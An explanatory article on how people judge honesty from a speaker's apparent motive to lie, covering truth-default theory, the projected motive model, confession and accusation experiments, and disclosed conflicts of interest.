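# Judging honesty by the speaker's apparent motive to deceive

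## What does it mean to judge honesty by motive?

Judging honesty by motive means estimating whether someone is telling the truth from what they would gain by lying. Researchers study it as part of deception detection, where most experiments have tested how well people can spot a lie from the way a speaker looks and sounds. In 2010 the communication researcher Timothy Levine and two colleagues tested the projected motive model, which holds that people know others lie for a reason and suspect a lie more readily when they can see such a reason. Levine later made the model part of truth-default theory, his general account of when people believe others and when they doubt them.

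Suppose a buyer is looking at a used car at a dealership. A passing stranger who once lived next door to the car's owner says it has never been in an accident. A few minutes later, the seller makes the same claim in the same words and much the same tone. Many buyers would trust the seller less. Nothing in the claim or its delivery would explain why, but the seller earns a commission on every sale, while the stranger gains nothing from being believed.

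### What a listener can go by

The buyer could start with the speaker's behaviour, such as a glance away, a pause or a change in the voice. Researchers call these behavioural cues when people take them as signs of lying or honesty. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, calls approaches that search for the right cues "cue theories", and he doubts that cues have much value for assessing a specific statement. Cues also occur together, and Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, calls the overall impression they create demeanour. He argues that listeners respond to this impression more than to any single cue. Some people's demeanour misleads almost everyone who judges them, because they lie smoothly or are honest but socially awkward.

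The buyer could instead examine the claim itself. An old invoice for crash repairs would contradict it, and so would a later remark from the seller about the garage that straightened the frame. In *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine (2014) uses "correspondence" for the fit between a statement and outside facts, and "coherence" for the logical consistency of what a speaker says. He considers correspondence generally more useful, but it requires the buyer to know something about the car already or to find it out.

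That leaves the speaker's incentive, which is whatever the speaker gains or avoids if the listener believes the statement or acts on it. A car buyer can know about the seller's commission before the seller speaks, even if the buyer can't check anything about the car. This makes incentives convenient to reason from, but their use is limited because the seller earns the same commission on a car with a spotless history. The commission gives the seller a reason to lie only if the car has been in an accident, and the buyer doesn't know whether it has.

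An incentive is a fact about the speaker's situation, whereas a projected motive is a reason to deceive that the listener attributes to the speaker, rightly or wrongly. A buyer who mistakes a passing stranger for the dealer's brother projects a motive onto someone who has no incentive to deceive. A buyer who has never heard of sales commissions may project no motive onto a seller with a strong incentive.

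### Lies, deception and suspicion

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the listener will believe it. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* gives the example of a politician who believes a patently false claim. A fact-checker could mark the claim as false, but the politician has not lied. Similarly, a seller who repeats in good faith what the previous owner said about the car is not lying, even if the car has been in two collisions.

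Deception includes lying, but it also includes misleading someone by omission or by selected truths, as when the seller mentions that the car passed its inspection last month and leaves out the collisions. Levine treats lies as one subtype of deception, but he sometimes uses the two words interchangeably because he thinks the different forms can serve the same purpose. The broader concept often matters more when judging honesty by motive. A commission gives the seller as much reason to leave out an accident as to deny one, so a buyer who takes the commission into account has reason to doubt both the truth and the completeness of what the seller says.

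Someone who is suspicious suspends judgment, neither believing the speaker nor concluding that the speaker is lying. A buyer who asks to see the service record is suspicious in this sense but has not yet accused anyone. Truth bias is the tendency to judge more statements true than false, regardless of whether they are true. Experimenters measure it as the share of statements that listeners judge true.

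### How well people judge strangers from behaviour

The standard figures come from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged the statements of strangers. In a typical study, 41 judges each watched or heard 16 messages, each from a different speaker and under a minute long. Usually half of the messages were lies. The judges had no training or equipment and had to decide on the spot.

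They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Because they called about 57% of all messages true, they correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Researchers call this difference the veracity effect. Schindler and Reinhard (2015), in *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, point out that the link between truth bias and the veracity effect is arithmetical. Someone who hears ten truths and ten lies and calls all twenty false will be right about every lie and wrong about every truth, without any skill.

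Schindler and Reinhard explain the direction of the bias by which error seems worse, doubting an honest person or believing a liar. Accusing a truthful friend may end the friendship, so in daily life people lean towards belief. A police officer may think it worse to believe a liar than to doubt an honest witness, and studies of police officers and of prisoners have found a lie bias, a tendency to lean towards disbelief.

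Bond and DePaulo calculate that the difference in how people judge lies and truths is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. But 54% accuracy is of little practical use to a buyer or a juror, and attempts to improve it have mostly failed. In 19 studies, police officers, judges, auditors and other presumed experts judged the same messages as laypeople and were no more accurate. People who saw silent video were right about 50.5% of the time.

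Making people more suspicious does not improve their overall accuracy either. Levine recounts an early experiment in which he and Steven McCornack warned participants that they might hear lies. The warning reduced truth bias without removing it. Later work showed that suspicious listeners catch more lies but also doubt more truths, and the two effects roughly cancel.

In their meta-analysis *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond attributed the low scores mostly to cues that differ too little between liars and truth-tellers. They found that people rarely watch for the wrong signs. If they are right, teaching people better cues can help only so much, and it makes sense to look at other information.

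The experiments withheld much of that information by design. Researchers gave judges no time to investigate and did not tell them what speakers stood to gain, which Bond and DePaulo list among the limits of the literature. Outside the laboratory, people who recall how they discovered a lie seldom mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They tend to mention physical evidence or information from third parties, which often came days or months later. Jurors discount an expert's testimony once they learn that the expert received a fee. Bond and DePaulo suggested that where deception is frequent, people may rely more on perceived incentives than on the speaker's behaviour. This was a conjecture in 2006, since the studies they had collected could not test it.

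Their data do show that incentives can affect behaviour in a way that confuses observers. In studies with video alone, judges called 54% of messages true when the speakers had no special incentive to be believed, and 47% when they had one. The authors interpret this to mean that people who fear disbelief resemble the popular image of a liar, whether or not they are lying. The two figures come from different sets of studies, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap. If the interpretation is right, an honest seller who badly needs the commission may look less honest because of that need.

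### Why accuracy depends on how many people are honest

The figure of 54% belongs to a world in which half of all statements are lies. Few real settings are like that. Levine and Hee Sun Park proposed a simple way to carry the laboratory figures over to other settings, the Park–Levine probability model. Multiply the accuracy for truths by the share of statements that are honest, multiply the accuracy for lies by the share that are lies, and add the two. With the averages above, if 90% of statements are honest:

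0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47% = 59.6%

Accuracy rises linearly with the share of honest statements, by 1.4 percentage points for every ten-point increase, although the listener has become no better at telling lies from truths. A useful comparison for this average judge is someone who believes everything.

| Share of statements that are honest | Accuracy of the average judge | Accuracy of someone who believes everything |
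|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.4% | 10% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 50% |
| 75% | 57.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 59.6% | 90% |

If more than about 55% of statements are honest, someone who believes everything will judge more of them correctly than participants in laboratory studies do on average. But this comparison counts believing a lie and doubting an honest statement as equal errors, and believing one lie about a car's brakes may do more harm than doubting many honest statements.

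The model assumes that listeners' success rates on truths and on lies stay the same when the share of honest statements changes. Bond and DePaulo make the same assumption in a similar estimate but doubt that it holds in practice, because people have some sense of where lying is common, and liars who can choose will seek out trusting targets. The experimental evidence, though limited, favours the model. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of honest messages in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. In all three, accuracy rose in a straight line with that share, both for people in the conversation and for those who only watched. Supporters of a rival account, interpersonal deception theory, maintain that listeners do respond to whether a speaker is lying, and that conversation makes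 a difference. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to the communication researcher Burgoon, presents the Park–Levine side of this disagreement.

How far to trust a verdict of "lie" also depends on the share of statements that are honest. Bond and DePaulo found that such verdicts were correct about 56% of the time when half of the messages were lies. If 900 of 1,000 statements were honest, the average judge would call 47 of the 100 lies false, but also 351 (39%) of the honest statements. Of those 398 accusations, 47 would be right, or about 12%.

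This is an application of Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability. After a listener learns a new fact, the odds that a statement is a lie equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of how often that fact accompanies lies to how often it accompanies truths. In the example, the earlier odds are 1 to 9. The average judge labels 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, a ratio of about 1.2, so the odds after a verdict of "lie" are only 1.2 to 9. Information is diagnostic when this ratio differs from one, meaning the information is more likely to accompany a lie than a truth, or the reverse.

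As with behaviour, the listener needs to know how often liars have a visible motive to deceive and how often truthful speakers do. If every seller at a dealership works on commission, honest and dishonest sellers have the same motive, so it can't help the buyer tell them apart. The commission could still be a reason to trust sellers less than passing strangers, if sellers as a group lie more often about cars.

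### Truth-default theory

The arithmetic of mostly honest settings is central to Levine's theory. He once blamed truth bias on lazy or faulty thinking, but in the outline on his website, *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he explains that he now considers it useful, because communication could hardly work if people had to verify everything and because most people are honest most of the time. He had planned to call the theory "Truth Bias Theory" and changed the word partly because "bias" sounds like a fault. The terms also differ in meaning, since a participant in an experiment who weighs a statement and calls it true may show truth bias, whereas in the truth-default people believe passively and the possibility of deception does not come to mind. Levine's favourite illustration is the research assistant who poses as a fellow participant in a psychology experiment. Real participants almost never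 suspect the deception, so their accuracy at detecting it is close to zero.

According to Levine, people leave the truth-default when a trigger makes them consider whether a speaker is deceiving them. His list of triggers, which he does not present as complete, contains a projected motive for deception, behaviour that looks dishonest, inconsistency within what the speaker says, conflict between the statement and what the listener knows, and a warning from a third party. A strong enough trigger, or several together, makes the listener suspicious, and they begin to look for evidence. Concluding that the speaker is lying takes more evidence than suspicion does. If the listener does not find enough, suspicion may persist for a time, but they eventually go back to believing. Evidence that clears the speaker leads the listener to actively judge the speaker honest. This process can happen after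 the conversation. A car buyer may first consider the possibility of a lie weeks later, on learning that the dealership pays its staff commission. Other researchers dispute that belief is a default, and *Lie–truth judgments*, by Levine and Street, compares his theory with an account in which people reason from whatever information they have.

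## Are people suspected of lying mainly when they have a reason to lie?

### The projected motive model

Levine's idea that a projected motive can trigger suspicion comes from the projected motive model, which he, Rachel Kim and Pete Blair introduced in *(In)accuracy at detecting true and false confessions and denials* (2010). The model's premise is that listeners assume other people lie for a reason and otherwise tell the truth. Levine thinks this assumption is broadly correct, but the model requires only that listeners hold it.

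Listeners look for a reason to deceive in the speaker's situation. They become suspicious if they find one and otherwise believe the speaker. They usually reach the same conclusion whether the statement is true or false. For example, a student accused of cheating in an exam would want people to believe their denial whether or not they cheated.

Confessions and denials make a convenient test because the obvious reason to lie is almost always on the side of the denial. A false denial could save the student from punishment, while a false confession would seem only to bring punishment on someone who doesn't deserve it. The model therefore predicts the following:

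| Statement | Visible reason to lie | Expected response | Listener's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True confession | None | Belief | High |
| False confession | None | Belief | Far below chance |
| True denial | Avoiding blame | Suspicion | Lower than for true confessions |
| False denial | Avoiding blame | Suspicion | Higher than for false confessions |

Listeners who judge by motive alone can be much more accurate about some kinds of statements than others. They believe true and false confessions equally often, and the same holds for denials. If they believe 90% of confessions, they will be right about 90% of true confessions but only 10% of false ones. If they believe 60% of denials, they will be right about 60% of true denials and 40% of false ones.

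These four figures average 50%. With equal numbers of each type of statement, the average is 50% for any values of *c* and *d*, because any gain in accuracy on true statements comes with an equal loss on false ones. An experimenter who reported only the average might conclude that people were guessing, when their judgments followed a simple rule.

The model predicts only that *d* should be lower than *c*. Suspicion is suspended judgment, so a suspicious listener who has to answer "true" or "false" could choose either. People may doubt denials more than confessions and still believe most denials.

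Accuracy far below 50% is unusual in this field, and Levine has argued that it needs a special explanation. In his 2021 commentary, he disputed another team's claim that distrustful people do much worse than chance because they rely on false beliefs about cues. Looking for a useless cue, such as averted eyes, should lower accuracy only to about 50%. For accuracy to fall well below that, the cue must be strongly misleading or the set of speakers very unusual. That argument applies to overall accuracy in telling truths from lies. Accuracy for false confessions alone can be very low without either condition, since people who believe nearly every confession will be wrong about nearly every false one.

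### Three experiments with cheating interviews

Levine, Kim and Blair took their confessions and denials from interviews about cheating. Before each interview, a student plays a trivia game for a cash prize with a partner who is secretly a research assistant. The experimenter leaves the answers within reach and goes out of the room for a few minutes, and the assistant suggests looking at them. Some students agree and others refuse. An interviewer then questions the student on camera about whether anyone cheated. The researchers know whether the student cheated, and the students who cheat choose to, whereas many deception experiments assign people to lie.

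In the first experiment, observers watched true and false confessions and denials, and judged whether each speaker was honest. They believed confessions more often than denials, whether or not the statements were true. As a result, they judged true confessions accurately but did much worse than chance on false ones.

An observer who sees a confession right after a denial may judge the two differently just because of the contrast. The second experiment ruled this out by showing each group of observers only one type of statement, and observers still believed confessions more readily than denials. The third experiment found the same preference among professional investigators, who might be expected to know that innocent people sometimes confess.

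People are more likely to believe an answer if they have heard someone question the speaker, but their judgments are no more accurate. Levine calls this the probing effect in *Deception and Deception Detection*. It can't easily explain the results, because the interviewer questioned both confessors and deniers.

A more serious limitation is that the observers knew they were judging honesty. Levine argues that asking people about honesty makes them consider the possibility of deception, which in his theory means they have already left the truth-default. The experiments therefore tested how people judge a statement once they are thinking about lies, but could not test whether noticing a motive would lead them to think about lies unprompted.

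### Is it the motive or the message?

The experimenters inferred each speaker's motive from whether the speaker confessed or denied, so any other difference between confessions and denials could explain why people believed the confessions. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) later assigned motives at random, giving some speakers an incentive to lie and others an incentive to tell the truth.

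One difference between denials and confessions is their wording. Ali and Levine (2008), in *The language of truthful and deceptive denials and confessions*, used software to count types of words in interviews from an induced cheating situation. Denials had shorter sentences than confessions, more negations, fewer past-tense verbs and more present-tense verbs. One would expect this if confessors describe what they did and deniers mostly have nothing to describe. An observer who finds a detailed account more convincing than a short "no" would be more likely to believe confessions, even without thinking about motives.

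Observers may also have believed confessions because they expect most confessions to be true. That expectation could come from experience, or from thinking about why anyone would confess, in which case motive would still matter, but only indirectly. Levine and Street compare truth-default theory with an account in which people weigh information by how diagnostic they think it is. That account could be compatible with either explanation. The two theories lead to many of the same predictions about behaviour, and greater belief in confessions fits both.

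Evidence from mock trials suggests that confessions persuade people even when they can see a reason for the suspect to confess falsely. *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, 2005) describes earlier research in which a confession raised the conviction rate even among mock jurors who considered it coerced and said it had not influenced them. These jurors had recognised police pressure, which is a reason to confess falsely. If people doubted speakers whenever they saw a motive to lie, the confession should have been much less persuasive. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a coerced confession can still be true, and jurors may have convicted on that basis.

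The Central Park jogger case shows how judging by motive could go wrong outside the laboratory. In 1989, five boys aged 14 to 16 confessed within 72 hours to an assault on a woman in New York, four of them on video. They immediately retracted their statements and said the police had coerced them, but juries convicted them. Thirteen years later, an imprisoned rapist, Matias Reyes, confessed that he alone had attacked her, and DNA tests supported his account. The boys had no obvious reason to confess falsely, but they had an obvious reason to retract their confessions. Someone judging by apparent motive would therefore have believed the confessions and dismissed the retractions. Whether the jurors reasoned this way is unknown, but the outcome was not unusual. Kassin and colleagues cite a review of sixty proven and probable false confessions in which 73% of the defendants who went to trial on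 the basis of their confessions were found guilty.

### False confessions by prison inmates

Kassin, Meissner and Norwick wanted to know whether people can recognise a false confession. They recruited men in a Massachusetts prison, paid them $20 each and recorded two interviews with each man. In one, he described the crime he was in prison for. In the other, he confessed to a crime that another inmate had committed. He had read or heard only a sentence or two about it and took a couple of minutes to invent the rest. The interviewer asked the same ten follow-up questions about both crimes. On the final tape, ten men confessed to offences such as burglary, armed robbery and car theft, and five of them were telling the truth.

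The judges were 61 students and 57 police investigators with an average of almost 11 years' experience. Some watched the video and others only listened. The researchers told them beforehand that some of the confessions were true and others false. Overall accuracy was 53.9%, almost exactly the average for deception experiments, but the students and investigators made different errors.

Honts, Kassin and Craig (2013), in *'I'd know a false confession if I saw one'*, repeated the study with confessions from 20 boys aged 17 and 18 in juvenile facilities in Idaho. Their judges were 401 college students, who also knew that some of the confessions were false. One group read transcripts, and another watched or listened to recordings. The accuracy rates in the two experiments averaged 52.8%.

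| Study and judges | True confessions believed | False confessions believed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kassin and colleagues, students | 62.9% | 46.1% | 58.8% |
| Kassin and colleagues, investigators | 63.8% | 67.1% | 48.3% |
| Honts and colleagues, students reading transcripts | 56.5% | 58.8% | 48.9% |
| Honts and colleagues, students watching or listening | 63.2% | 49.6% | 56.8% |

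The investigators recognised true confessions about as often as the students did, but they accepted many more of the false ones. Investigators who watched the video believed 74% of the false confessions and 58% of the true ones. Investigators were also more confident than the students. Those with more years of service accepted more false confessions.

In earlier studies of denials, investigators tended to think that suspects were lying. If police officers were simply prone to see lies, they would have doubted confessions as well. Kassin and colleagues concluded that the investigators were presuming guilt, since a guilty person lies when denying the crime and tells the truth when confessing. The projected motive model predicts the same pattern for a different reason. The two explanations make different predictions about a father who confesses to causing a crash in which his son may have been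 driving. An investigator who presumes that the suspect is guilty should believe him, whereas one who looks for a motive should wonder whether he is protecting his son.

In real investigations, probably far fewer than half of all confessions are false, so the investigators might have done badly because they expected the same of the test, where half were false. To check this, Kassin and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which they showed the same video to 20 new investigators and 21 new students and told them that exactly half of the confessions were false. Investigators now judged 51.5% of the confessions true, compared with 65.4% in the first experiment. Their accuracy was still no better than chance, at 48.5%, and they remained more confident than the students.

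Changing how many false confessions the investigators expected removed their bias, even though the men on the tape had no more visible reason to confess falsely than before. This suggests that beliefs about how often people lie can affect judgments of confessions independently of the speaker's motive. However, the groups were small, and people who know that half of the answers should be "false" may split their answers evenly without becoming more doubtful of anyone.

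The students' results also fit poorly with a simple version of the model. In the three sets of results in the table, they judged 55% to 58% of the confessions true, counting true and false ones together. In deception experiments generally, people judge about 57% of statements true. If confessions were especially believable because the speaker had no visible motive to lie, the students should have believed more of them than that.

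The instructions may explain this. Judges who know that some of the confessions are false also know that some speakers had a reason to confess falsely, even if only because a researcher asked them to. That undermines the assumption that nobody would confess to something they hadn't done. The prison studies show that people don't automatically accept confessions once they expect some to be false. But the studies included no denials, so they can't show whether the same students would have believed denials even less.

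The judges got little help from the wording of the confessions. In the study by Honts and colleagues, the boys spoke an average of 441 words when they told the truth and 304 when they lied, but students who read the transcripts were right slightly less than half the time. Those who heard or watched the boys did somewhat better. In the adult study, listening without watching had improved accuracy, but Honts and colleagues found no reliable difference between audio and video.

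The inmates were not under pressure when they lied, and the researchers told them almost nothing about the crimes they were falsely confessing to. False confessions in real cases often follow hours of interrogation, during which a suspect may learn details from the police and repeat the story many times. Kassin and colleagues think such confessions could be harder to recognise than the ones on their tape. They also note that their inmates seemed to be practised liars, which may have made the task unusually difficult.

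### How often are confessions false?

The prison studies used equal numbers of true and false confessions. This helps measure whether people can tell them apart, but if false confessions are rare, it exaggerates how often people would be wrong to believe a confession. Levine later re-examined data from several versions of the cheating experiment, with 485 participants in total. In some versions, the interviewer accused the participant or falsely claimed to have evidence. Participants often confessed truthfully but seldom falsely.

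For someone who believes every confession, the error rate is simply the share of confessions that are false. If one confession in fifty is false, this person will be wrong 2% of the time. The judges in the first experiment by Kassin and colleagues believed 63.6% of true confessions and 56.1% of false ones. If they kept to those rates, they would be wrong about 37% of the time, almost always because they doubted someone who was telling the truth:

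0.98 × 36.4% + 0.02 × 56.1% = 36.8%

So the readiness to believe that makes people very inaccurate at judging false confessions can make them very accurate at judging confessions as a whole. The 2010 experiments revealed a weakness in how people judge confessions, but it would rarely matter in the cheating game.

Rejecting every denial can lead to more mistakes than believing everyone. Suppose that 100 people play the game and 30 cheat. Of the cheaters, 20 confess and 10 deny it, while all 70 honest players deny cheating. Someone who believes every confession and rejects every denial will judge the 30 cheaters correctly but all 70 honest players wrongly. Someone who believes everybody will judge 90 of the 100 correctly. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters that the model predicts suspicion of denials rather than outright disbelief. An interviewer who responds to a denial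 by looking for evidence may catch some of the 10 liars without accusing the honest players.

In truth-default theory, getting liars to confess is also a recommended way to detect deception. Levine counts confessions among the main ways people discover lies in everyday life. A confession helps detect a lie only if it is likely to be true, so the scarcity of false confessions among the 485 participants supports the recommendation, at least for situations like the cheating game.

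Other experiments have produced false confessions, however, and Levine acknowledges that their results conflict with his theory's predictions. He suggests that the theory may not apply to confessions. He also proposes that the studies may differ in participants' motives to deceive, in what participants are trying to achieve by speaking, and in demand effects (participants doing what they think the experimenter wants). An innocent person who confesses to end an unpleasant interview, for example, has a motive to lie, but observers may easily miss it. Some false confessions may not be lies, since an innocent person can come to believe the accusation.

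A police interrogation can supply such motives, unlike a short interview about a trivia game. Long detention, false evidence, and suggestions of leniency can each give an innocent person a reason to confess, and Kassin (2025) recommends limiting all three. An observer who sees only the final confession sees none of them, which is one argument for recording the whole interrogation.

It is difficult to establish how common false confessions to the police are. Confessions appear in 20–25% of the cases in which DNA evidence later exonerated someone, but this is a share of known wrongful convictions, not of confessions. A survey of more than ten thousand Icelandic students, which Honts and colleagues cite, comes closer to measuring the rate. Of the students who said the police had interrogated them, 12% said they had given a false confession. Some of the others presumably never confessed to anything,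 so the proportion among students who had confessed must be higher. These reports are unverified, and some of the students may have had reasons to deny their guilt afterwards. But if the reports are even roughly accurate, believing every confession would be much riskier for the police than for the interviewers in Levine's cheating experiments.

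## How much does a known motive lower belief outside confessions?

Observers in Levine's cheating experiments had to infer each speaker's motive from whether the speaker confessed or denied. Researchers can test the effect of motive more directly by showing people the same statement and varying what they know about the speaker's reasons for making it. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, Schemmel, Steinhagen and colleagues (2020) did this with an accusation of attempted sexual assault.

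### An accusation with and without a motive

The 300 participants, almost all German-speaking students, read online that a Ms. K. had accused her colleague Mr. H. of assault. About a third also read that she might have a reason to lie. Mr. H. had recently won a promotion ahead of her and thought she wanted revenge, and a colleague had heard her shout at him two days before the alleged assault. Another third read that the two had always worked together without trouble and that Ms. K. had recently won a promotion herself. The control group read nothing about their relationship.

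Each participant then read one of three versions of Ms. K.'s account. The researchers varied its quality using criteria-based content analysis, a method for assessing witness statements. The method is based on evidence that true accounts generally contain more of certain features than invented ones, such as unusual details, remembered conversation and admitted gaps in memory. The richest version had 992 words. The researchers removed some of these features to make a medium version of 528 words, and more to make a thin one of 297. Participants rated the content and then judged the accusation on a scale from 1 (fabricated) to 4 (true). The table shows how many chose 3 or 4.

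| Quality of the account | Told of a motive to lie | Told of no motive | Told nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 88% | 94% | 82% |
| Medium | 59% | 91% | 88% |
| Low | 52% | 74% | 84% |
| All three versions | 67% | 86% | 85% |

Knowing about a motive lowered belief by about 18 percentage points overall. The drop came from readers of the medium and thin versions of the account, though more than half of them still believed Ms. K. Readers of the richest version believed her whether or not they knew of a motive. Each cell of the table contains only 31 to 35 people, so the individual percentages are rough.

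Learning that Ms. K. had no motive made no reliable difference compared with learning nothing. This asymmetry suggests that people believe by default. Someone with no prior assumption about a speaker's motives should become more trusting on hearing that there is no motive, and less trusting on hearing that there is one. Someone who already assumes the speaker has no reason to lie learns nothing from having that confirmed, but a great deal from hearing of a motive.

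The control group seems to have assumed that there was no motive for a false accusation. At the end, participants rated whether the background information suggested such a motive, from −2 (clearly yes) to +2 (it spoke against one), with 0 for no relevant information. The controls had no such information, yet their average rating was 0.31, not significantly different from the 0.53 average among people who had read that all was well in the office.

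The controls also noticed that the thin account had poorer content than the rich one, but they believed it just as often. Readers who knew of a motive rated the content much as the others did, but they believed Ms. K less when it was poor. Truth-default theory would predict this if the motive acted as a trigger that made people look for evidence. However, readers who had learned that there was no motive also believed the thin version somewhat less, so the contrast between the groups is imperfect.

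A listener who weighs motives all the time could produce the same asymmetry by expecting them to be rare. Suppose the controls thought there was a one in ten chance that Ms. K. had a motive, and would otherwise have judged her as the two informed groups did:

0.9 × 86% + 0.1 × 67% = 84.1%

That is very close to the 85% who actually believed her. The result therefore counts against the idea that people think motives to lie are common, but it can't show whether the controls believed her passively or made a favourable guess. Schemmel and colleagues had expected the "no motive" information to raise belief, and they used truth-default theory to explain why it didn't. They also suspect that a quiet office was too weak a reason to rule out a lie. Belief was already at 85%, so it had little room to rise.

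Mr. H.'s denial may account for some of the 18-point drop in belief. The readers who learned of a motive also learned that he denied everything and claimed he had never visited Ms. K. in her office after work. A denial contradicts the accusation whatever her motives are, and truth-default theory treats conflicting information as a separate trigger. The study also could not show whether suspicion made anyone more accurate, because the researchers had invented the accusation and there was no true answer to compare judgments against.

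### Speaking against one's own interest

If a reason to lie makes a speaker less believable, a speaker who argues against their own interest should be more believable. In a 1966 study by Walster, Aronson and colleagues, described in a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. A Macmillan psychology textbook presents the same principle and a related one, that readers trust a reviewer who seems to have no stake in the sale. It describes how advertisers exploit this trust by paying writers to pose online as delighted customers and make deliberate typing errors.

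This is compatible with the accusation study, in which the absence of a motive gained Ms. K. nothing, because having no reason to lie is different from having a reason to keep quiet. Listeners already assume that most people have no reason to lie. A criminal who calls for tougher policing stands to lose if the audience agrees, and the likeliest explanation for his doing so is that he believes what he says. He also starts with little credibility, so he has more to gain than an ordinary accuser whom most people already believe.

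Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) explained such effects by what audiences expect. An audience may expect a one-sided message because the speaker's background has limited what they know, or because the speaker would find it awkward to tell that audience their real opinion. When the speaker says something unexpected, the facts seem to be part of the reason. Only the second expectation concerns honesty. A lifelong steelworker who defends the steel industry may be sincere but badly informed, and a listener could discount his opinion without suspecting him of deception. Persuasion experiments usually measure whether people come to agree with a speaker, so researchers can't tell from a change in agreement alone whether people doubted the speaker's sincerity or knowledge.

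### When listeners miss the motive

Readers of the accusation study were given the motive, but a customer in a shop usually has to work it out while talking to the salesperson. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, studied when people do this. They proposed that persuasion knowledge, which is what consumers believe about sellers' motives and tactics, affects how people see a salesperson only if they infer that the salesperson may be acting from a wish to persuade.

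A customer can take a salesperson's compliment as friendliness. Seeing it as part of the sale takes some attention, because the customer has to think of a second explanation. Campbell and Kirmani compared customers, whose minds were busy with the encounter, to onlookers who were free to think. Both groups took the salesperson's motive into account when it was easy to notice. When it was harder to notice, the customers were less likely to consider it and rated the salesperson as more sincere than the onlookers did.

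Most of the evidence for the projected motive model comes from onlookers, who watch a recorded interview or read a file about Ms. K. and have nothing else to attend to. Someone in the middle of a conversation may miss an incentive that the same person would spot on video. These experiments may therefore overstate how often a motive arouses suspicion in everyday life.

Noticing that someone is trying to persuade does not always reduce trust. *Beyond Skepticism* describes four studies in which thinking about persuasion made consumers find a seller more credible. People know that sellers can persuade honestly as well as dishonestly, so a motive to persuade is a weaker reason to doubt someone than a motive to lie.

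### Suspicion does not turn a statement around

A listener who notices a motive to deceive may take the statement as a sign that the opposite is true, or may treat it as weak evidence either way.

*Suspicion and Dispositional Inference* (Hilton, Fein and Miller, 1993) found that people who suspected someone's motives thought more actively about why that person acted as they did. They were also less prone to the correspondence bias, the tendency to take behaviour as a sign of a person's real character or opinions even when circumstances could explain it. In earlier experiments by the same group, observers who learned that a man had merely followed instructions still drew conclusions about him that matched his behaviour. Observers who suspected he was trying to ingratiate himself, or avoid a job he did not want, resisted those conclusions. A further experiment showed that suspicion had not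 made observers generally unwilling to draw conclusions about people.

An employee who wants a promotion has a reason to praise the boss's plan whether or not he likes it. His praise is about equally likely either way, so it is not evidence that he likes the plan or that he dislikes it. A colleague who reasons well should return to what they believed about his opinion before he spoke and look elsewhere for information.

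Ratings of Ms. K.'s accusation averaged near the middle of the scale partly because readers who knew the same facts, including her motive, disagreed, some firmly. The average was 2.65 for the medium account and 2.48 for the thin one, and the midpoint was 2.5. The scale had no middle answer, so nobody could choose to be undecided. If every reader had wavered between "rather fabricated" and "rather true", the standard deviation would have been about 0.5. It was about 1.1, so many readers must have chosen the extremes.

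### When children begin to discount self-interested claims

Mills and Keil (2005), in *The Development of Cynicism*, told children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade stories with ambiguous endings. In each story, a character made a claim about the outcome that either suited or went against the character's interests. For instance, a runner in a close race might claim to have won or lost. The older children believed claims that went against the speaker's interests and discounted claims that served them. According to the news report *Kids are cynics, too?* (2005), children could do this from age seven.

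In a second experiment, children explained why a character had said something false. They could call it a lie, a mistake or a bias, meaning that the character's wishes had affected their judgment without their knowing it. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, even six-year-olds tended to call a false claim a lie if it served the speaker and a mistake if it did not. Only the 12-year-olds often chose bias.

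Six-year-olds could therefore use a motive to explain a falsehood once they knew it was false, at about the age when children are only starting to use motives to decide what to believe. Explaining a known falsehood is easier because the child needs only a reason for it. To judge an unverified claim, a child has to think of the speaker's interests unprompted and trust the claim less because of them. The projected motive model concerns this harder task.

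People learn about bias later than they learn about lies and mistakes, and someone who doesn't yet understand it will treat a sincere speaker with a strong incentive as either honest or corrupt. *Developing the Bias Blind Spot* reports that when children begin to understand bias, from about seven, they already think other people are more prone to it than they are. Adults have the same blind spot.

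### Disclosed conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest arises when someone's professional duties diverge from their personal interests, as when a doctor prescribes a drug made by a company that pays her as a consultant. Regulators often require professionals to disclose such conflicts, assuming that people who know about an incentive will correctly allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues instead that listeners discount advice from biased advisers too little even when they know about the bias, and that disclosure can make the advice itself worse.

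In their first experiment, which Cain also describes in a dissertation with the same title, 147 students either estimated the value of the coins in six jars or advised the estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away and earned more for closer estimates. Some advisers also earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was too high. Advisers with an incentive to push estimates up gave average advice of $20.16 when estimators did not know about the incentive and $24.16 when they did. When estimators knew, the gap between the advice and their own estimates was less than $2.50 wider, and the increase was not statistically significant.

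The jars were a poor test of how much people should have discounted the advice, because participants generally underestimated the coins and inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 participants, therefore used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators received photographs, maps and details of each house, and advisers also knew its tax valuation and the prices of comparable homes. Each pair stayed together for four rounds. Advisers who had to disclose their incentive copied the disclosure by hand beneath their advice. The houses had sold for an average of $190,384.

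| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average estimate | Estimator's earnings per house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate, not disclosed | $204,331 | $202,529 | $1.86 |
| Accurate estimate, disclosed | $204,640 | $203,835 | $1.86 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | $236,138 | $221,209 | $1.37 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $255,394 | $229,605 | $0.87 |
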